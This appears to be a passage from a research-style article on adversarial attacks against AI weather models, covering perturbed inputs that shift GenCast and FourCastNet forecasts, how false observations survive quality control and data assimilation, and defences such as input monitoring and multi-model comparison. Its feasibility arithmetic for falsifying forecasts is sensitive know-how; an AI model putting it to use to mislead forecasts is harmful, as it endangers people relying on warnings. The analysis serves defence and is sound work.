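Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020. In the altered forecast, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before reaching land, so the heavy rain disappeared from the target region. A forecaster could find this sequence believable.

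The altered forecast for the European heatwave of 2006 was less convincing. The heat disappeared from neighbouring areas as well as the target region, and forecast temperatures around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10°C. Imgrund and colleagues attribute this to optimizing for the lowest possible temperature and suggest that a specific target temperature would avoid it.

For Hurricane Katrina (2005), the unaltered forecast took the storm to the New Orleans area, but the altered one took it to a different landfall that the researchers had chosen. A reader of the altered forecast would have seen no sign that New Orleans was in danger. The researchers picked these three events themselves, so the cases show that GenCast's forecasts of real disasters can be changed this way, but not how often it would work.

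### What "0.1% of the measurements" means

Imgrund and colleagues summarize the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which they compare to tampering with one weather satellite. In their experiments, the "measurements" are the gridded state that the model receives after data assimilation, not instrument readings. The perturbation covers every variable at all 65,160 grid points and both input times, which is more than ten million values, so the 0.1% figure doesn't mean that the other 99.9% stay untouched.

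The percentage is a budget for the size of the change. Imgrund and colleagues measure it against the background error, which is the typical difference between a short forecast and the finished analysis. Their wording allows two readings. The perturbation could be 0.25% as large as the background error, or it could raise the total noise by 0.25%. The second allows a much larger change, because independent errors combine as squares. If we measure noise by its variance, a perturbation 5% as large as the background error raises the total by only

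$$0.05^2 = 0.0025 = 0.25\%.$$

With a background error of 1 K, the perturbation would be 0.0025 K on the first reading and 0.05 K on the second, which equals the median change in Vonich and Hakim's heatwave experiment.

The detection results fit the second reading better. Imgrund and colleagues imagined a defender who knows exactly how much error an analysis should contain and checks whether it has more. With ten million values, the defender could measure the variance to within about 0.045%. On the first reading, even the largest permitted perturbation would add only 0.0006%, which is too little to detect. Yet the same check caught 46% of the false temperature extremes made with a rival method, even though that method's perturbations were on average slightly smaller than the maximum.

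Their own method had a 3.07% chance of detection for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. They conclude that statistical detection isn't a viable defence. The check generously assumes exact knowledge of the natural error, whereas a real centre has only an estimate. But the result is narrower than the conclusion, because the rates apply only to the smallest change that produced an extreme. The increases of 25 degrees or 221 mm came from larger changes, which the idealized check would probably catch under the second reading of the budget.

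Like a mean-square penalty, the check measures only the total amount of noise and ignores how it is arranged. Imgrund and colleagues accept that a test for physical inconsistency might do better, but they did not try one. The 3% figure therefore applies only to this check, and a test that measured the pattern of the noise could have a different rate.

Imgrund and colleagues estimated a single satellite's share of the observation error by dividing by the number of satellites. About 100 contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the error, and they capped their perturbations at a quarter of that to be cautious. They did not alter a satellite's data and follow it through data assimilation, the step that combines observations into the gridded initial conditions. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* cites the study as showing that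 perturbations "equivalent to tampering with a single weather satellite" can misdirect forecasts. The study shows that the perturbations misdirect GenCast, but it assumes that they are equivalent to tampering with one satellite.

### Controlling only part of the state

Anyone tampering with a real forecast would control much less than the whole grid. If the gradient were equally large everywhere and each value could change by at most a fixed amount, someone who controlled 1% of the values would get 1% of the shift possible with the whole grid. To get the full shift, they would have to make each change 100 times as large, for example 5 K instead of 0.05 K. Real gradients are uneven, as the moist filament in the Xynthia study showed, so controlling the most sensitive 1% would produce a larger shift than this. But a falsifier with access to only some of the data can't choose where the sensitive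 region will be on a given day.

Arif and colleagues tested limits of this kind on FourCastNet. They tried to make its 24-hour temperature forecast resemble the weather of day five, first by changing all 20 of the model's variables and then by changing only the temperature two metres above the ground. The two forecasts were similar. They also confined the change to a patch over South America, with a penalty on abrupt edges that removed the patch's visible outline. The forecast changed within the patch but did not come to resemble the target. They suspect that the model mixes information between neighbouring regions, which dilutes a local change. The patch result is the most direct evidence in these studies that restricted control makes a targeted change harder, though it comes from one model and one region.

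They describe their perturbations as imperceptible and smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. Both descriptions need care. The noise had a size of 0.3, presumably in units of each variable's standard deviation, and it covered all 20 variables. The temperature-only change had 0.565 times the noise's overall size, but it was packed into a single variable. Its typical size there was

$$0.565 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.76$$

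standard deviations. If temperature has a standard deviation of 15 K over the globe, that is about 11 K, and any forecaster would notice it. The patch had only a tenth of the noise's overall size, but if it altered temperature alone, it touched about 0.3% of the input values, and the same arithmetic gives a typical change of 0.6 standard deviations.

The noise comparison is also uneven, because FourCastNet's tolerance refers to the average of an ensemble of noisy forecasts, and averaging cancels much of the noise's effect on each one. The lead time is 24 hours, so a large change in temperature may only have to persist until the next day. The study is good evidence that a falsifier can push FourCastNet's temperature forecast towards a target with a large change, but weak evidence that a subtle one would work.

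### What carries over from the hindcasts

The correction experiments support one conclusion about falsification, that small changes spread over a wide area, no larger than the errors already in an analysis, can substantially change a forecast, as the heatwave and typhoon experiments showed.

The gains from improving forecasts can't be used to estimate how often falsification would succeed. The 86% reduction is an average cut in squared error, not a success rate. All 732 optimizations succeeded, but each aimed at weather that the atmosphere did reach from a start very close to the one in ERA5, and the control forecast already followed that weather for several days. An invented target may not be reachable from any nearby start. A slightly warmer afternoon may be easy to produce, while snow in July may be out of reach of any change small enough to hide.

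The lead times also differ. Most of the 86% comes from errors that had ten days to grow. The GenCast attacks targeted forecasts two days ahead, when people trust a forecast enough to evacuate a city but small changes have had less time to grow. A falsifier could target day ten instead with a smaller change, but fewer people would act on that forecast, and newer forecasts would replace it before the day came.

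A success rate for steering one model's forecasts would be weak evidence of how easily another model could be steered. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) added the same strong random noise, one standard deviation in every variable, to the inputs of several learned models. Aurora and the spherical version of FourCastNet damped the noise and went on to produce realistic weather. Pangu-Weather also damped it but settled into unrealistic fields. The noise severely disturbed the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS. It was random rather than crafted to steer a forecast, but models that respond to it so differently are unlikely to be equally easy to steer.

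## What stands between an altered state and an operational forecast?

The experiments that falsified forecasts altered the model's gridded input directly, but an outsider would have to introduce false readings from a thermometer, a balloon or a satellite. Those readings would have to pass quality control and still have an effect after they are weighed against other observations in data assimilation. That effect would then have to grow in the model without forecasters noticing.

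Someone who broke into the centre's computers could skip the early steps and alter the analysis directly. Only ordinary computer security guards against that. But an intruder with such access could probably also alter the finished forecast, without computing a gradient.

### One false reading

In April 2026 someone seems to have tampered with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature there jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on 15 April, and each jump set the day's maximum. The prediction market Polymarket uses the station's readings to settle bets on the daily high. Météo-France, the national forecasting office, referred the case to the police. The apparent aim was to win bets, and there is no sign that anyone tried to mislead a weather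 model.

Before a centre uses a reading, it compares the reading with the previous short forecast and with neighbouring observations. Suppose the short forecast and the thermometer both have typical errors of 1 K. The difference between them is then typically $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.4$ K. A difference of 4 or 5 K, about three times as large, would stand out, especially if no nearby station warmed. A reading that is 1 K too high looks like an ordinary error. Quality control therefore limits how wrong a single reading can be, but lets small errors through.

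Data assimilation then dilutes what is left. It weights each source of information by the inverse of its error variance, so for a single temperature the weight of observation $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1/\sigma_b^2 + \sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the typical error of the short forecast, or background, and the $\sigma_j$ are those of the observations. With ten observations and a background that are all equally accurate, each gets a weight of 1/11. One reading that is 1 K too high therefore raises the analysis by 1/11 K, or about 0.09 K.

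That is more than the median temperature change in the optimized heatwave hindcast, under 0.05 K. But the optimization altered millions of values at once, in a pattern computed from the gradient, while one false reading alters a single patch of the map. To produce the hindcast's largest change, 0.81 K, the reading would have to be wrong by 8.9 K, and quality control would very probably reject it.

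### Many false readings

Dilution works because accidental errors are independent and mostly cancel. If the ten observations have independent errors of about 1 K, they typically move the analysis by $\sqrt{10}/11 \approx 0.29$ K. If all ten are 1 K too high, they move it by $10/11 \approx 0.91$ K.

| Observations, besides the background | Shift if one reading is 1 K too high | Shift if every reading is 1 K too high |
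|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 K | 0.50 K |
| 5 | 0.17 K | 0.83 K |
| 10 | 0.09 K | 0.91 K |
| 100 | 0.01 K | 0.99 K |

Adding observations reduces the effect of one bad reading, but not of an error they all share. Quality control also works poorly on shared errors, because the short forecast looks wrong when ten stations agree with one another. Centres estimate and subtract steady biases in satellite data, using more trustworthy instruments such as balloons as a reference. This works best for lasting faults, since the estimate takes time to adjust.

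The practical difficulty is controlling enough readings. Balloons, aircraft, buoys and about a hundred satellites belong to many countries and organisations, so shifting all the readings over one region would mean tampering with several unrelated systems. A single satellite instrument supplies many readings with the same calibration, but in a well-observed region the readings from other instruments outweigh them.

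The readings must also add up to a pattern that the model will amplify. In the full assimilation system, a matrix $K$, called the gain, takes the place of the factor 1/11 and turns changes in the readings, $\delta y$, into a change in the analysis. To shift the forecast by $s$, a falsifier needs

$$L K\,\delta y \approx s,$$

where $L$ is again the model's response to a change in the starting state. This is harder than $L\delta \approx s$, because the assimilation only makes changes that resemble typical forecast errors: smooth over hundreds of kilometres, with temperature and wind roughly in balance. It can't reproduce the fine detail of an optimized perturbation. The falsifier would also need to know $K$, which depends on the day's observations and on how far the centre trusts each of them.

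The protection is weaker where observations are sparse. Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) describes widespread reports that staff cuts have forced the US National Weather Service to scale back balloon launches. A spokesperson for the service replied that there is still "a wealth of weather data collected each day". In the simplified example, losing five of ten observations raises the effect of a 1 K error in any remaining one from 0.09 K to 0.17 K.

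### From the analysis to the forecaster

Models don't amplify every error in their starting state. Vonich and Hakim added random noise to GraphCast's initial geopotential field, at about a quarter of the typical analysis error. The resulting differences shrank at first, then doubled daily from about day three. Noise that doesn't look like weather dies away early, but the effect of a false observation shrinks less because assimilation has already smoothed it into a weather-like pattern.

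An ensemble gives some protection against a small shift in the analysis, but little against a large one. In the ten-observation example, the analysis has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$ K, and a well-designed ensemble scatters its members about that widely. One false reading moves the centre of the ensemble by 0.09 K, less than a third of the scatter, so many members still start close to the true temperature. Ten coordinated readings move it by about three times the scatter, and the chance that any of 50 members starts at or beyond the true temperature is then about 1 in 15. The real atmosphere has far more than one dimension, but there too, the members of an ensemble centred on a wrong analysis agree with one another and share its error.

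Comparing forecasts from several different models is a better check. Most of the gain from GraphCast's optimized states did not carry over to Pangu-Weather, so a change that exploits one model's quirks should often make its forecast disagree with the others. The check can still fail, because the perturbation that pushed Typhoon Chanthu 1,400 km off course in FuXi did the same in the physics-based model WRF.

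Forecasters can compare models, look at earlier runs and check the first hours of a forecast against incoming observations, but those early hours may reveal little. In the artificially intensified version of the 2021 heatwave, the altered forecast differed little from the control six days before the peak. A sudden change between runs isn't suspicious in itself, because individual models' forecasts already change suddenly without tampering. A forecaster who sees one model depart from all the others will usually give it less weight, whatever the cause. An automated system that acts on a single forecast may not make that comparison.

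### Each new analysis weakens the change

Newer forecasts soon follow a false one. ECMWF's ensemble AIFS runs every six hours, so a forecast made two days ahead is followed by eight more before the day arrives, each based on newer data.

The old error does not vanish completely, because the short forecast from the altered analysis becomes the background for the next one. With ten correct observations, the background again gets a weight of 1/11. If the error grows by a factor of 1.4 over the 12 hours between analyses (the rate at which it would double in a day), then 0.09 K becomes

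$$0.09 \times 1.4 \times \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.012\ \text{K}.$$

Where only one observation is available in each cycle, a shift of 0.5 K shrinks to about 0.35 K after one cycle and 0.25 K after two, so it takes a day to halve. Over a poorly observed ocean, a single bad reading could matter for several days.

To keep a false forecast in place, someone would have to alter the observations again for each new run, and the change that worked yesterday would probably no longer be right. In Vonich and Hakim's study of 2020, the correlation between optimized perturbations fell to about 37% of its initial value when the start times were 1.0 to 1.5 days apart. Perturbations to height persisted longest, while those to temperature and wind were already much less alike 12 hours apart. Departures from normal weather in ERA5 stayed correlated for considerably longer, so the weather changes more slowly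 than the adjustments GraphCast needs.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty. The correlation compares fixed points on the map, so a perturbation that travels east with a storm counts as lost even if it keeps its shape. The researchers also optimized each initial state separately for a two-week global forecast, and a falsifier targeting one city two days ahead would need a different change. But the falsifier would still have to recalculate the change between the arrival of the observations and the start of the forecast.

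The effect can also fade within a single forecast. Hoffman and colleagues describe a physics-based simulation of Hurricane Andrew in which small temperature changes removed all damaging winds over land six hours later. The winds soon returned, and they concluded that a continuous series of changes might be necessary. They were studying how to weaken a real hurricane, but someone trying to remove one from a forecast would face the same problem.

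### What could remove these barriers

Beucler and colleagues name two models that forecast directly from observations, Aardvark Weather and ECMWF's GraphDOP. A network trained this way learns how much weight to give each instrument, and probably learns to average redundant readings, but nobody sets the weights explicitly and a centre can't inspect them as easily. The gradient also runs straight from the forecast to the instrument reading, so a falsifier no longer needs to work out $K$. A centre can still screen the data before the network receives them. None of the attack studies tested a model of this kind, so it is not known how much protection is lost.

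Comparing models is also a weaker check when they start from the same analysis. AIFS and the physics-based IFS both start from ECMWF's analysis, as do many forecasts that other groups make with open data. If that analysis is wrong, the models can agree on the wrong forecast. Comparing forecasts from two centres that run their own assimilation is a better test, although both centres use data from many of the same satellites.

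Openly published weights help anyone trying to falsify a forecast, but they also let small teams check a model for weaknesses or use it where no comparable forecast existed. Hudson reports that India's government sent 38 million farmers monsoon forecasts made with the help of the open NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AI systems. Withholding the weights would also have stopped most of the research in this field.

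Physics-based runs remain useful for comparison even where learned models are more accurate, because the two are less likely to share the same faults. A centre that stopped running them to save money would lose that check. It could also lose the analysis, since the assimilation uses a physics-based model to produce its background. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, so will the training data and initial conditions of learned models. They add that even networks that work directly from observations rely on products that include physical modelling.

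### How forecast centres see the risk

The fullest institutional treatment so far is *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for Destination Earth, an EU programme that builds detailed digital simulations of the planet and that ECMWF helps to run. Mahendran and colleagues wrote it for the IT company Eviden. Two of its three reviewers work at ECMWF, but a disclaimer states that the views are the authors' own, so it isn't an official ECMWF position.

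They write that attacks on AI weather models have occurred only in theoretical settings and would take considerable expertise and persistence. But they see motives for such attacks, because forecasts affect prices in farming, energy and commodity trading. They consider false input to a running model more serious than false training data, because corrupted training data would affect only future models, and changes to a record as well documented as ERA5 would be easy to spot. False input would usually require a breach of hardware, data transmission or a computing centre. They think a state might manipulate its own weather satellites.

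They are too confident in calling such changes "unfeasible" for physics-based models because of the cost and time. Plotkin and colleagues strengthened two hurricanes in a physics-based model, and Hoffman and colleagues' simulations moved Hurricane Iniki far enough to miss Kauai. ECMWF also runs an adjoint of its model in every assimilation window. A well-equipped group could probably do the same calculation, so keeping physics-based models in use makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

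Of the defences they discuss, training the network on altered inputs looks the least promising. Unlike an image classifier, which should give the same answer when a few pixels change, a weather model should sometimes give a very different forecast when its starting state changes slightly. Training that makes it less sensitive to such changes could also make it less accurate. They suggest this training only for cases where a model reacts strongly to a change and the atmosphere would not.

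The white paper also recommends monitoring the input. A centre could test whether the day's data have an unusual statistical distribution, whether they follow plausibly from the previous state and whether each station agrees with its surroundings. It could also hire a team to attack the system and report the weaknesses. The paper accepts that a careful attacker might evade the monitoring, so its main defence is to secure the data at their source. It gives no detection rates, and its suggestions have not been tested on a working forecast system.

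The EU's AI Act doesn't regulate weather forecasting as such, because national governments are responsible for issuing warnings. Mahendran and colleagues therefore propose voluntary codes of conduct that would cover cybersecurity and human oversight.

The airport case two months later drew more attention to the subject. *Experter varnar*, from the Swedish news service Omni, points to an MIT Technology Review opinion piece, *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026). One of its four authors works on AIFS at ECMWF. They think monitoring can usually catch tampering with one station, although they note that members of a French climate association found the Paris readings by chance. They worry more about small, plausible changes at many stations. Careful checks can take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule. They call for continuous monitoring of stations, tools that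 test AI models for manipulation, and a duty for everyone from station operators to forecast users to report what they notice.

By early October 2026 no centre seems to have reported an attack on a forecast, and neither ECMWF nor the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appears to have published its own estimate of the risk. NOAA launched a suite of AI-based global models in late 2025. The public argument in the US has been about whether the agency still collects enough data. The amount of data also affects how far one false reading could move an analysis.

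### Using the gradients to protect and improve forecasts

A forecast centre can use the same gradients itself, starting with the analysis. If the gradients take little compute, the centre could search for the state several days ago from which the model best matches everything observed since, then continue that run into the future. The ERA5 system, by comparison, fits 12 hours of observations. This search resembles Vonich and Hakim's optimization, but it needs only past observations, so a centre could do it in real time. Longer windows help most where observations are sparse, because an error too small to detect at first may grow large enough to detect a few days later.

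Model error limits how long the window can be. In the 2020 hindcasts, the average optimized forecast was as inaccurate on day 15 as an ordinary one on day 5. A two-week window ending today would therefore describe today's weather about as badly as a five-day forecast, and far worse than an ordinary analysis, even with ERA5's complete maps to fit. Useful windows are probably a few days long, unless the method also corrects the model's errors along the way, which again requires the difficult step of telling the two kinds of error apart.

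To choose where to send aircraft or launch extra balloons, a centre needs to multiply the gradient by the uncertainty of the analysis, because the starting state may already be accurate where the gradient is high. In this made-up example, every observation and the background have errors of 1 K:

| Region | Gradient (forecast units per K) | Uncertainty of the analysis | Likely forecast error from this region | Effect of one reading 1 K wrong |
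|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten observations | 5 | 0.30 K | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| One observation | 4 | 0.71 K | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The second region has the smaller gradient but contributes more error. One more balloon there would reduce its contribution from 2.8 to 2.3, while the same balloon in the first region would reduce the error by less than 0.1.

Observation targeting may still help less than hoped. Lloveras, Doyle and Durran (2025), cited by Vonich and Hakim, used an adjoint model to examine a failed forecast of a US East Coast cyclone, and the paper's title asks whether targeting can be "a wild goose chase". The optimization experiments suggest two reasons for doubt. First, the median temperature change for the heatwave was about 0.05 K, and an instrument with an error of 0.5 K needs $(0.5/0.05)^2 = 100$ independent readings to measure an average to within that amount. Second, the helpful changes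 covered the whole globe, and an aircraft can sample only part of a sensitive region.

The last column of the table is a map of exposure to bad data in miniature. For a real forecast, a centre would carry the gradient back through the model and then through the assimilation:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = K^{T} L^{T}\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial b}$$

Here $J$ is the forecast quantity of interest, $b$ the forecast and $y$ the list of readings. The result has one entry per reading and shows how much an error in that reading would change $J$. Before issuing a hurricane warning, a centre could look up the few instruments that most affect the predicted landfall position and check them by hand, or rerun the forecast without them. If leaving out one buoy moved the predicted landfall a long way, the forecasters would know to check that buoy. The calculation is simpler for a model that works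 directly from observations, and Mahendran and colleagues expect such models to make it easier to measure what each observing system contributes.

Hoffman and colleagues propose searching for the worst case in a similar way. They add a damage term to the two misfits that 4D-Var already minimizes, to the background ($J_b$) and to the observations ($J_o$):

$$J = J_b + J_o + w_d J_d$$

The term $J_d$ falls as the forecast damage rises, and the weight $w_d$ sets how strongly the search favours damaging forecasts. If a severe storm appears while $J_b$ and $J_o$ are still small, the storm is consistent with what the centre knows, and forecasters shouldn't dismiss it. Repeating the search for each county would give a map of relative risk. A centre could also reverse the sign of $J_d$ and look for the smallest change to the initial state that makes a forecast storm disappear. If that change is well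 within the uncertainty of the analysis, the forecast is vulnerable to both honest errors and deliberate ones.

Such maps are only reliable if the gradient is right, and learned models can have spurious sensitivities, as SFNO did high in the atmosphere for Storm Xynthia. Mahendran and colleagues add that someone could alter the input so that the forecast stays the same and only the explanation changes. A centre that used one gradient map to choose which instruments to check could then check the wrong ones, so computing the map with two different models would be safer.
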